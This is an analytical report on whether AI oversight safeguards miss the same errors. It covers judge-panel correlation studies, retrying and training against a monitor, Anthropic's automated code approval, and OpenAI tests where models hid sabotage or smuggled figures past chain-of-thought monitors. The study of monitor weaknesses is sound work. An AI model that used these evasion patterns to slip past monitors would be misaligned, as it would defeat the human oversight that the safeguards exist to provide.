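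Voting still helped. The average program failed on 387 inputs, but when Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three and took the majority answer, the average fell to 131. They regard this as strong support for using several versions, which it is for this one specification. But voting cannot correct the circle mistake when two of the three programs make it.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covered more tasks, testing twelve models in five languages on 224 programming-contest problems. They first discarded programs that failed basic tests. On average, 88% of the remaining programs solved their problem completely, and a majority vote of five programs raised this to 91%. That improvement was 44% of the gain they calculated for independent failures. When all five programs came from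 one model, it was only 24%.

Reading the faulty code showed that different patterns of failure often had one cause. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different ways, but most relied on overall quantities such as the size of a grid and ignored how the values were arranged. Comparing which tests each program failed would have made the programs look more diverse than they were.

Unlike Kim and Goel, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures had less in common with those of other models, apparently because the stronger models avoided simple errors that weaker ones kept making. Of 254 programs that were too slow for one problem, 209 came from four models, and none came from the strongest. The studies measure different things (choosing the same wrong answer on a quiz, failing the same tests in code), and Nogueira and colleagues left out the very largest models,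 so it is unclear whether two better payment monitors would miss more of the same frauds or fewer. Better monitors also miss fewer frauds overall, so their errors could be more similar without the two missing more of the same frauds.

### Selection against a monitor

Safeguards can also start to miss the same cases after deployment, if a company lets an agent try again whenever a monitor flags its action.

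Suppose the agent writes new wording for a wrong payment request each time it submits it. One wording in ten is convincing, and M and H each miss 60% of those and 1% of the others. With one attempt per payment, M again misses 69 of the 1,000 wrong payments, and both miss about 36. If the company lets the agent reword a blocked request up to nine times, and H sees only the version that M passes, M lets through about 511 and about 267 get past both. These figures are illustrative, and real attempts would resemble one another more than this assumes. More wrong payments get through because retrying selects wordings that M can't recognise as wrong, and most of those are hard for H too. This happens even though neither safeguard has got worse and the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone.

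Training against a monitor has a similar effect. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 wrong proposals, M catches 931 of them, and the company uses M's objections to train the agent. If the agent stops making 900 of the errors that M catches, 100 remain. M misses 69 of these, so its miss rate has risen from 6.9% to 69%. This is a good outcome overall, because the agent makes far fewer errors and no more get through than before. The danger is that training may also teach the agent to replace errors that M catches with errors that M misses. In both cases M's old miss rate no longer applies. In the example, a company that removed H because of the old rate would be relying on a monitor that catches only 31% of the remaining errors.

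Adding more monitors has a limited benefit when they share some of their errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, August 2026) analyses a system that produces several candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest average score from a panel of judges. Each judge's error has a part that all the judges share and a part of its own. Averaging reduces the individual parts but not the shared part. If half the variance of each judge's error is shared, a panel of five reduces the variance of the average error by 40%, and a panel of 500 by about 50%.

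The error that the judges share can't be found from their scores alone. If every judge overrates an answer by two points, the scores look just as they would if the answer were two points better. Disagreement shows only the judges' individual errors, so they may all agree and still be wrong. Afrin and Shihab prove that finding the shared error requires evidence from outside the panel or further assumptions. For the payments company, the outside evidence could be a supplier's confirmation that the money was due.

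They also work out how far the search for a high score can exploit what remains. If the system chooses among K candidates, and the judges have no constant bias for that request, the winner's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

√(2 × v × ln K)

where v describes how widely the panel's average error can vary. With 10 candidates this limit is 2.1 times the square root of v, and with 1,000 it is 3.7 times. The limit grows slowly but doesn't level off. It is a ceiling under assumptions about how errors are spread, not a forecast. The proof also covers a system that adapts each attempt to earlier scores, but only if the judges stay equally reliable on the adapted attempts, which is just what one would doubt when an agent learns from a monitor's objections.

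Afrin and Shihab cite earlier experiments in which panels resisted this better when the judges already differed before their final training. This fits the causes above, because two copies of M with different final instructions still share almost everything that came before those instructions.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

The methods that developers use to make models safe in the first place may also fail on the same cases. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined which of seven conditions could make each of seven such methods fail.

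The methods are:

- Human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer.
- AI feedback, in which another model gives the ratings according to written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model.
- Debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering, in which engineers alter internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty.
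- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals.
- Iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task among weaker models and trains a stronger model on the combined result.

"Yes" in the table means that Dung and Mai think the condition could defeat the method.

| | Costs too much to adopt | Extreme or sudden gains in ability | Early deception by the model | Collusion between models | Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | Checking is as hard as doing | Safety training carries over badly |
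|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

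The three methods that fit most easily into current training (the first three rows) have nearly the same weaknesses. Adding weak-to-strong training to AI feedback gives no extra protection against any condition on this list. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because only the condition in the last column defeats both, though it is unclear whether developers can combine them.

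A developer can use this kind of analysis to decide where to look for a shared cause of failure before anything has gone wrong. It can't supply a joint miss rate, because a "yes" covers anything from a small risk to near certainty, and two methods with the same weakness might still fail on different cases. Some entries are debatable even by Dung and Mai's own account. Their table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text they say it may be prone to both. They call the work exploratory and leave out monitors and other safeguards around a deployed system, which they consider promising additions because these work differently from the methods they analyze.

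### Can an attacker make independent safeguards fail together?

One objection to this whole approach is that correlations describe cases nobody chose, while a capable adversary can look for a case that defeats every safeguard at once. A fraudster who knows that M reads the invoice and R reads the vendor record can forge the invoice and get an employee to change the record. M and R will then both pass the payment, even if their past misses were independent. A sufficiently capable AI system that wanted to get around its safeguards could do the same, so a table of shared weaknesses might give false comfort.

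The objection holds for such an attack, which no correlation from ordinary use can rule out, but it is much weaker for ordinary errors. Nobody designs a misread amount to get past both M and H, so the overlap in their past misses is a reasonable guide to the overlap in future ones, as long as the agent and the invoices stay much the same.

Separate safeguards also make an attack harder. The fraudster now needs access to two records instead of one, and each step is another chance to get caught. The payments company should therefore ask what an attacker would have to control to defeat M and R together, and who could control it. An agent that keeps retrying is partly like an attacker, because it can find a gap in several safeguards, though without intending to.

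### Do narrowly scoped agents share blind spots?

Clinton describes Anthropic's code review system, in which each agent has a narrow task and its own context (the text it works from). He claims that such agents don't share blind spots. This claim is easier to assess if we distinguish between never looking at the flawed code and looking at it but failing to recognise the flaw.

Narrow scope helps with the first. A general reviewer with a long list of concerns may skim the part that checks passwords, but an agent whose only task is to review that part probably won't. Each agent has its own context and retrieves information about past incidents, so two agents can also have different evidence.

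None of this changes what the model can recognise. If Claude doesn't know that a function is unsafe, an agent assigned only to find unsafe functions will probably miss it, and so will the other agents. Claude also writes about 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, so the author of a flaw and all its AI reviewers may lack the same knowledge.

Varying the instructions alone may do little to prevent shared failures. In the coding experiments, Nogueira and colleagues asked models for a direct answer, step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional solution. Programs written under different instructions failed together almost as often as programs written under the same ones. This tests Clinton's claim imperfectly, because all three instructions set the same task, while his agents have different tasks. Changing the form of the work may help a little more. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications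 via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated requirements into formal logic. When two translations were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25% of the time if they used the same formal language and 22% if they used different ones. On a second set of problems, the figures were 10% and 6%.

Clinton also argues that if one agent makes a mistake, other reviewers can catch it, but narrow scope limits this. Suppose the payments company runs three copies of M, one for amounts, one for duplicates and one for bank details. If the first misses a wrong amount, neither of the others checks amounts, so the company has only one monitor for that error. The copies can back each other up only where their tasks overlap, and there they assess the same case with the same training.

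Other parts of Anthropic's process depend less on the common model. Fixed scanners examine the same changes, people review a sample of the automated approvals weighted toward risky code, and some codebases always require human approval. The security team also tries to slip malicious changes past new review agents before trusting them. The team could test Clinton's claim directly by having several agents with overlapping tasks examine each planted change and recording which agents miss it.

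## How can independence be measured, and how long does a measurement hold?

To find out whether H and M miss the same wrong payments, the payments company needs payments that it already knows to be wrong. Old frauds, supplier complaints and audits supply some, and the company can plant others. It then does three things:

1. It mixes the wrong payments with correct ones. A reviewer who sees nothing but wrong payments soon rejects everything, and the correct ones show how many false alarms each safeguard raises.
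2. It runs every safeguard on every payment separately. H doesn't see M's score, and H gives a verdict even on payments that M has already stopped. In daily operation a second safeguard may never see those payments, so nobody learns whether it would have caught them.
3. It notes which safeguards missed each wrong payment and counts the combinations.

For the illustrative 1,000 wrong payments, 100 of which are hard for both H and M, the expected counts are:

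| | M catches | M misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H catches | 898 | 33 | 931 |
| H misses | 33 | 36 | 69 |
| Total | 931 | 69 | 1,000 |

The coincident-failure ratio is the number of observed joint misses divided by the number expected if the safeguards were independent. The expected number here is 1,000 × 0.069 × 0.069, or 4.76, so the ratio is 36 / 4.76, about 7.6. A ratio of 1 means the misses are independent, and a ratio below 1 means the safeguards miss the same cases less often than independent ones would. With the alternative monitor, which does worse on a different 100 payments, 1.3 wrong payments got past both safeguards, a ratio of about 0.27.

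For a model that does the work and a model that checks it, Ghanem defines the ratio as the checker's miss rate on the first model's errors divided by its miss rate on errors from elsewhere. If M misses 12% of the agent's wrong payments but 6% of those that employees planted (illustrative figures), the ratio is 2, and M is a poor choice to check this agent. The company needs this ratio as well as the ratio for H and M, because two safeguards can be independent of each other even if one shares the agent's blind spots.

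### Reading the ratio

The ratio's maximum depends on the miss rates, because the cases both safeguards miss can't outnumber the cases the better one misses. For H and M the maximum is 69 / 4.76, or 14.5. In Anthropic's test of people approving dangerous commands, the ratio was 1.1 but could not have exceeded 1.16, so a value near 1 is little evidence of independence.

Ghanem wants companies to report the ratio for each type of error, with a confidence interval, because a checker may be independent of a coding model on memory errors but tend to miss the same access-control errors. In the payments example, the ratio is 1 among the easy payments and 1 among the hard ones, because the example assumes that H and M judge payments of equal difficulty independently, but it is 7.6 when the two groups are pooled. A ratio of 1 doesn't mean the safeguards work well on a group, since 36 of the 100 hard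 payments still get past both. The joint miss rate determines the losses, and the ratio measures how far off the company would have been if it had estimated that rate by multiplying the safeguards' separate miss rates.

### Correlation and effective votes

Studies of AI judges usually report the correlation of errors instead. For two safeguards with miss rates p and q, it is

correlation = (joint miss rate − p × q) / √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

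The numerator is the covariance from Eckhardt and Lee's argument. For H and M, the numerator is 0.0313 and the denominator is 0.0642, so the correlation is about 0.49. A correlation of 0 means that their misses are uncorrelated, and 1 means that they always miss the same cases.

With more than two judges, researchers average the correlations over all pairs and convert the result into an effective number of votes, the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

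effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean correlation)

where k is the number of judges. The formula comes from survey statistics, where ten members of one household tell a pollster less than ten strangers. It asks how many independent judges would make the average error vary as much as it does for this panel. With zero correlation the answer is k, and with perfect correlation it is 1. As k grows, the number approaches 1 divided by the mean correlation, so at a correlation of 0.4 even a thousand judges are worth only 2.5.

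### Nine judges, 32 judges, 21 judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven developers. For each pair of sentences, the models judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct. Across 1,000 pairs, the models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31).

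All nine models on the panel were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. The majority was right on 72.0% of pairs and the best single model on 71.8%. On three other sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points. Using models from different developers helped very little. The average correlation was 0.39 between models from different developers and 0.44 between models from the same one, and the three most similar pairs of models all came from different developers.

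Kohli also tried to separate shared difficulty from other causes by sorting the pairs by how much people disagreed about them. Difficulty measured this way accounted for only 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 14% with a finer sorting. This means only that human disagreement is a poor guide to which cases the models find hard. It doesn't rule out Eckhardt and Lee's explanation, because a sentence that people find clear can still be hard for every model.

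Adding more judges didn't help. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used 32 models as judges on the same three kinds of language question and got between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. A different panel of 32 labelling toxic comments was worth 1.68 effective votes.

In the same study, the panel's effective number depended on what was being measured, so "two votes" should not be taken as a fixed property of a panel. Li and colleagues also calculated that 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people would reproduce the spread of human opinion as accurately as the panel did, and that 4.2 to 6.5 would show as much variety in their deviations from that spread. All three calculations used the same model answers. A company that quotes an effective number therefore has to say what it measures.

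They also found that replacing one or two of the most accurate models in a panel with weaker but less similar ones raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. They selected and scored these panels on the same questions, so a company would probably see a smaller gain on new questions.

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, combined seven models with three prompts each to make 21 judges. The judges checked labels for 12,726 products, such as whether the text supports "colour: silver". The mean correlation between judges was 0.36, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. No single judge beat the panel, and three models with one prompt each did better than one model with three prompts (91.8% against 89.9%). A panel can therefore be useful even when its effective number of votes is far below the number of judges the company pays for.

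### What carries over to stopping payments

These judges chose labels or preferred answers. In Kohli's main test, each judge was wrong about a third of the time, the majority decided, and nobody was trying to fool the judges. By contrast, monitors that check payments before they go out miss far less often, an objection from any one monitor is enough to hold a payment, and some of the cases come from fraudsters.

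How much an extra monitor helps depends on the decision rule. If the monitors' judgments are averaged or put to a vote, monitors with the difficulties of H and M have an effective number of no more than about two, however many the company adds. But if any one of them can stop a payment, a third monitor still helps, and joint misses keep falling, from 36 with two safeguards to 8 with five. This assumes that each monitor has a separate 40% chance of catching a hard payment. If all of them accept the same letterhead for the same reason, joint misses stay at 36.

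The size of the correlation doesn't carry over either. In Zanolini's payment test, which record a monitor read mattered much more than who made the model. The measurement method does carry over, and so does one fairly robust lesson, that unanimous approval is weaker evidence of safety than the number of approvers suggests.

### How many harmful cases does it take?

Good safeguards rarely miss the same case, so a test may well find no joint misses even if the true rate is above zero. If the true joint miss rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n harmful cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. With zero joint misses in 100 cases, the company can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no joint misses, which is three years of wrong payments at the illustrative company. If one joint miss is found in the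 3,000, the bound rises to about 0.16%.

The million correct payments don't add to n, which counts only harmful cases. Near copies of a harmful case add little information. If the company makes 3,000 test payments by varying 30 forgeries, a monitor that recognises a forgery will probably recognise its variants too, so the test is worth closer to 30 cases than to 3,000.

In the Amazon audit, an expert checked 100 products on which all 21 judges and the original label agreed, and overturned none of the labels. The judges were unanimous on roughly 4,600 products, so more than a hundred of those labels could still be wrong. Scarinci and colleagues report the result as 0 out of 100, but they also state that unanimous labels were 100% accurate, which is a stronger claim than the sample can support.

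Multiplying the miss rates of M and R can't replace a large sample, because it assumes the independence that the company set out to test. If M and R each miss none of 100 wrong payments, each has a miss rate below 3%. Multiplying gives a joint miss rate below 0.09%, a bound that would otherwise take about 3,000 cases to establish, but 100 cases can't show independence at that level. The argument from independence is probably so attractive because it seems to require so few cases, and it deserves suspicion when nobody has measured the joint misses.

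When one safeguard is quick to run, the test can validly use fewer reviews by the other. M can judge 3,000 planted payments in little time and would miss about 207. Any joint miss must be among those 207, so H needs to review only these, hidden among ordinary payments. A separate random sample then gives H's overall miss rate for the ratio.

Even a thousand cases give only a rough estimate. The 36 observed joint misses could by chance have been anywhere from about 25 to 50, so the true ratio could be anywhere from roughly 5 to 10, which is still easily enough to reject independence. With 100 cases, the company would expect only three or four joint misses and could easily see just one.

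### Pairs don't determine the whole set

A company that tests three safeguards two at a time and finds every pair independent still doesn't know how many wrong payments get past all three. Suppose that H, M and R each miss 100 of 1,000 wrong payments, and that each pair has 10 joint misses, as independence predicts, so all three pairwise correlations are zero. If the three safeguards were mutually independent, one payment would be expected to get past all of them. The actual number could be 10, if every pair misses the same 10 payments, or zero, if the three pairs miss separate groups of 10.

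An effective number of votes has the same gap, because it uses only the average over pairs. So the company should record which safeguards missed each payment and count the cases that every safeguard missed, as Kohli did with the 51. This count may need a much larger sample than estimating a correlation does, because the sample has to be large enough to bound how often all three safeguards miss the same payment.

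### Planted errors and missing ones

These measurements assume that the test cases resemble the harm the company will face. An employee who plants a wrong payment to test the safeguards tends to change one digit or invent a supplier, whereas a real fraudster may copy the tone of a long correspondence. Past cases are more realistic, but the company has only the ones somebody caught, so they overrepresent the kinds that are easier to catch.

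Ghanem compares the agent's own errors with independently planted ones, which shows whether the source of an error changes M's miss rate. The company can make a similar check on H. If H catches 90% of planted wrong payments but only half of the real ones that suppliers later complained about, the planted ones are too easy. Ghanem also advises keeping test cases secret and replacing them regularly, since an attacker who learns them can avoid what they cover. A vendor that trains its next monitor on last year's test cases would unintentionally spoil them just as thoroughly.

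The company's logs can't replace planting wrong payments, because they don't show how many wrong payments both safeguards missed. If both safeguards judge every payment, the logs show 33 wrong payments that only H caught, 33 that only M caught, and 898 that both caught. When two surveys count the same animals, ecologists estimate how many both overlooked by multiplying the number only the first survey counted by the number only the second counted, then dividing by the number both counted. Here that gives 33 × 33 / 898, or about 1, but the true number is 36. The method fails because it assumes that the two safeguards miss payments independently, so it returns roughly what independence would imply and can't test the assumption.

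The Amazon team had the same problem on a large scale. They sent a product to an expert only if the panel contradicted the original label, so no person inspected the other 86%. Without a further audit, any error shared by the label and the panel would have counted as a correct label. An audit of 400 products on which the two agreed overturned 12 labels. After weighting the results, the team estimated the remaining error at 2.37%, or about 270 products.

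### How a result expires

A measurement of independence applies only to the safeguards tested, as they were set up, on the mix of cases used. The payments company's result can stop holding even if the company doesn't change M. A newer agent makes different mistakes, as the section on removals described, and a vendor may change the model behind M while keeping its name. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the model names they requested don't prove which version the provider served. That uncertainty is a bigger problem for a company that dismissed H because of M's test result than it is for researchers.

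The effects of prompt changes are less predictable. In Kohli's study, rewording the instructions or reversing the order of the options left the panel at about 2.2 votes, but asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Most edits to M's prompt may be harmless, but the company can learn which ones only by rerunning the test. A new tool can also create a link between M and R. If M starts to look up purchase orders in the database that R uses, a wrong entry there can mislead both.

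A change in the mix of cases can make the ratio misleading. Suppose fraudsters improve, and half of the 1,000 wrong payments are now hard instead of a tenth. H and M each miss 305, and 180 get past both. If their misses were independent, 93 would be expected to get past both, so the ratio falls from 7.6 to 1.9. The safeguards look much more independent than before, even though five times as many wrong payments go out. A panel that looks diverse on one sample may also not look diverse on another. Li and colleagues split 1,000 questions into two halves and ranked many panels by diversity on each. The two rankings matched closely for one type of question, with correlations above 0.9, but for another type the correlations were only between 0.37 and 0.55.

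### A monitor that weakened without changing

OpenAI provided an unusually well documented case in September 2026. Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a task before it acts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which a monitor had to work out what a model had done, for example whether a hint had influenced its answer or whether it had cheated on an impossible coding task. The monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol throughout. It did worse when it read the reasoning of the new model, Astra, than when it read that of Sol, Astra's predecessor. (Sol was judging its own kind of reasoning in one case and not in the other, which may account for some of the gap.)

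Most of the decline occurred because Astra writes less. Its reasoning is shorter, more often empty, and more often lacks the evidence the monitor needs. When Astra did reason at length, the gap mostly closed, but it remained on two tests. In those, something in the task had shifted Astra's answers, but its written reasoning gave a justification that sounded independent of that influence. Similarly, if the payments company switched to a new agent that wrote two lines where the old one wrote a page, M would catch less, even with the same code, prompt and threshold as last month.

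A monitor that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. Part of that improvement is real, but part came from a test in which both models smuggled out confidential figures and Astra hid them badly. Astra put the figures in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler tricks such as acrostics. Monitors that saw everything generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

OpenAI also measured how well models can control their reasoning when asked, for instance by avoiding certain words, because a model that can do this might also be able to hide a plan. Among passages of similar length, GPT-5.5 followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. This is an indirect warning sign. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI researchers found in some tests that models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. But when OpenAI told models to sabotage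 its code and hide the sabotage, Astra was substantially better than Sol at getting past a monitor that read only the reasoning. A monitor that read both reasoning and actions, and was tuned to catch nearly everything, caught almost all of the sabotage.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use of Astra with tools. An inventory of safeguards would therefore show more monitoring than before, but only the tests reveal that the reasoning monitors read became less informative at the same time.

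The same overview reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI takes this as evidence of better behaviour, and it may well be, but the count alone can't rule out a weaker monitor, which would also raise fewer flags. OpenAI later added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability.

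There had been some warning of the decline. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this way of monitoring "fragile". Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI attributes the decline partly to greater ability and partly to architecture, training methods and the cost of long reasoning, all of which are likely to keep changing. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned. The figures have already changed again with a later version. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades reasoning monitors better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

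### When to measure again

Ghanem recommends a new measurement whenever the model, vendor or fine-tuning changes on either side of a pair. For the payments company that means the agent as well as M. The same reasoning extends to a few other events:

- Someone edits M's prompt, or changes what M or H sees before deciding.
- A safeguard or the agent gets a new tool, data source or permission.
- The mix of payments shifts, for example because the company enters a new country or a new kind of fraud appears.
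- The test cases leak, or a vendor trains on them.
- A wrong payment turns up that every safeguard passed.

Measuring again after a change to M's alert threshold takes less work if the company saved M's scores and not just its verdicts. The company can then recount the misses at a threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.5 without running anything again. However, H's verdicts stay valid only if H never saw M's alerts.

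Some changes don't justify a retest on thousands of cases. The company could instead reserve 200 wrong payments and run M on them after each update, and also every week in case the vendor has made an unannounced change. M would normally miss about 14, so a jump to 28 would be noticeable. There would be only about 7 joint misses, too few to show anything but a drastic change. In Kohli's study, 200 questions were enough for a stable estimate of the effective number of votes, but only because the judges were wrong so often.

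When a wrong payment gets past every check, the company should look for similar ones among payments already made and add that type to the test set, because the logs leave such cases out. If the company predicted one joint miss in ten years and finds two in a month, it doesn't need 3,000 more cases to know that its old measurement no longer holds.

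## What has happened where human review was reduced?

Software companies now let models approve work that only people used to approve, and Anthropic has published the most detail about this. In March 2026, Anthropic said its Code Review product would not approve code changes because "that's still a human call". By October, some changes to Claude Code were being merged without human approval, and in November Anthropic began selling a tool that lets customers do the same.

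The Claude Code team reduced human review in steps. In June, Fung (2026) wrote in *Running an AI-native engineering org* that people no longer reviewed everything, only code where their expertise mattered, such as security-sensitive parts. After a talk with Anthropic staff in July, Willison noted that people still reviewed critical changes by hand, but that the team increasingly relied on automated review for the "outer layers" of the product.

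### How a change gets in without a person

Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's own code, according to Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, a post written with two colleagues. The team wants most changes to go in with at most one person involved, who can be the author, and with no increase in incidents or reverts. (A revert undoes a change that has already gone into the shared code.) A typical change goes through these steps:

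1. Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change without having seen the first agent's work.
2. Fixed checks run, including tests on every platform. A failure blocks the change.
3. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on each finding. A separate security review also runs. An open finding from either review blocks the change.
4. A classifier rates the risk of the change, which determines how many people have to approve it.
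5. The checks run again on the latest version of the shared code. Anthropic's employees usually get new features first, and the public gets them gradually.

A Japanese summary of the post, @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, gives the three risk levels:

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind an off switch | None, if the automated reviews pass |
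| Medium | Ordinary product changes, the automatic updater, the model's standing instructions | One |
| High | The riskiest code and a few special cases | Two |

A second classifier can still flag a change for human review when the first one doesn't. For some parts of the code, a person has to approve every change regardless of the classifiers' results.

That last rule is a fixed check against misjudged risk ratings. A change to billing code goes to a person even if it looks harmless to every model involved. For changes the rule doesn't cover, a learned classifier decides which ones people see, as if M chose the payments that H reviews. A flaw subtle enough to get past the reviewing agents may also lead the classifier to rate the change as low risk, and then no person reviews it.

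Anthropic uses a similar division across the whole company, where people check the risk-weighted sample of automated approvals mentioned earlier. Clinton adds that the company logs the reasoning behind every automated approval. Anthropic has also reduced human review at the planning stage. Its security team used to assess the design of each new project, but once the team trusted Claude's risk ratings, it let project teams approve their own plans if Claude rated the launch low risk.

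The sample could provide the most direct evidence about what automated approval lets through. Suppose people check a random 500 of 10,000 automated approvals and decide that 5 were wrong. The company would expect about 100 wrong approvals overall, though with only 5 found, the true number could easily be half or double that. If the sample is weighted toward risky code, the estimate needs to correct for that. Clinton doesn't say how many approvals people check or how often they disagree with the model.

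### The reported results

From June to September 2026, the Claude Code team more than doubled the number of changes it merged into its shared code, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. These are Anthropic's own figures, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) notes that nobody has checked them independently.

The share of changes that are reverted can fall even when more bad changes get in. Suppose the team merged 1,000 changes in June and reverted 5% of them, then merged 2,000 in September and reverted 3%. The share would have fallen by 40%, but the number of reverts would have risen from 50 to 60. These figures are illustrative, since Anthropic published only the relative changes. The share is the better measure of how reliable each change is, but users are affected by the total number of bad changes.

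The figures also don't isolate the effect of fewer human approvals. The team was improving its automated reviewer over the same months, and its coding models may have improved too. If agents split work into smaller changes, each change is less likely to need a revert. The team had no comparison group of similar changes that people still approved.

Anthropic has better evidence that the automated reviewer finds real problems. After the company introduced it, the share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. In one case it flagged a one-line change that would have broken the login system of a live service, and the engineer said they wouldn't have caught it. These results are a good reason to add such a reviewer, but they don't measure how many additional problems a human approver would catch.

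Clinton also cites Intercom, a customer-service software company that automatically approves 19% of its code changes. Its deployment rate doubled while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%. These figures are second-hand and lack a comparison group. Downtime also depends on how quickly engineers restore the service, so Intercom could have had just as many faults and recovered from them faster. People presumably still approve most of the other 81% of changes, which may include those most likely to cause an outage.

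### What reverts and outages leave out

A faulty change is reverted only if somebody notices the problem, traces it to that change and decides to undo it. Engineers often write a quick correction or turn off the new feature instead. Both are standard options in the Claude Code team's process. Since agents make corrections easy to write, the share of changes that are reverted could fall even if just as many were faulty.

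Some mistakes also take a long time to surface. A change that went in on the last day of September had only about two weeks to cause trouble before Anthropic published its figures in mid-October. A security hole may cause no revert or outage until an attacker finds it.

In *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), a software developer who publishes as paddo looked through his logs for changes that Claude had reviewed and that another company's model then reviewed as well. One flaw he describes counted a refund twice after a payment service timed out, and another let one user read another user's files. Neither would necessarily have taken the service down.

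He found 51 such second reviews. In 45 of them, the other model reported at least one bug that held up when Claude checked it, and 29 found a serious one. This comes close to measuring how many bugs a second model catches that the first missed, which counting reverts can't do. paddo calls the result "a signal, not a benchmark", which seems right, because the 51 reviews are far from 51 separate cases. The 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and one large change accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews that found a serious bug. Some code also changed between the two reviews, so some of the bugs may not have been there for the first review to catch. Claude also decided which findings were real.

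He criticizes Anthropic's process because every reviewer he could find in its description is Claude, including the agents that vote on one another's findings. He adds that changing models doesn't always help, since his own tests included one change that no model from any company got right. The fixed checks in Anthropic's process and the people who approve riskier changes don't have Claude's blind spots, but low-risk changes go in without human approval.

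Review also helps a team understand its own code, a benefit that failure counts can't measure. Wang lists this understanding as one of review's two purposes. According to @IT, nobody on the Claude Code team understands the whole program, and the team considers this unnecessary because Claude can explain any part in writing within minutes. That may work well on an ordinary day, but it is harder to know how well it works during an unfamiliar failure, when Claude's explanation may contain the same misunderstanding that caused the fault.

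### How the team looks for its reviewer's misses

Wang calls the revert and incident rates a guardrail. If they rise, the team has only moved human work from reviewing code to repairing it. Nothing yet tightens the approval rules automatically when the rates rise, so somebody has to notice the increase and act on it. @IT reports that the team's engineers want an automatic mechanism before they allow more changes without human approval, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) also notes that the team lacks a control it says it needs.

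The team also tests its automated reviewer on past failures. Engineers who know the code collected changes that had caused incidents or had to be reverted, and confirmed where each bug was. The team runs the reviewer on this set every day and scores it again after any change to its instructions, tools or model. This should quickly show if an update makes the reviewer worse at finding known kinds of bug, but the set leaves out bugs nobody has found.

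One change to an internal tool went through more than 50 rounds of review and correction overnight. The team found that about 59% of the code the reviewer kept flagging had already been there at the first review. The reviewer had missed these problems at first, then found a few more in each round. A clean first review would therefore have been weak evidence that the code was sound.

The team changed its rules for repeated reviews so that they end sooner. The share of internal changes that passed after one round rose from 65% to 78%, and the share that needed five or more rounds fell from 8.9% to 1.5%. The process became faster, but these figures would look the same if the reviewer had stopped reporting some real bugs. That is presumably why the team also tracks the share of known bugs the reviewer catches.

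### The same option for customers

Anthropic announced Claude Ship on 23 November 2026. It combines Code Review with an agent that fixes problems and another, Claude Approvals, that approves changes. Each customer writes a plain-language policy stating which changes Claude may approve and which need a person. The Tech Portal, citing the product's documentation, reports that a change can be merged without human involvement if the policy allows it and automatic merging is on.

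Help Net Security describes an example from Anthropic. After a customer misunderstood a page of documentation, a product manager asked Claude whether anyone was fixing it, and Claude proposed a correction. Code Review found no serious problem, a documentation reviewer signed off, and Claude Approvals accepted the change, which went in that evening. Documentation is a sensible place to start reducing human review, since a mistake in a help page is usually easy to correct.

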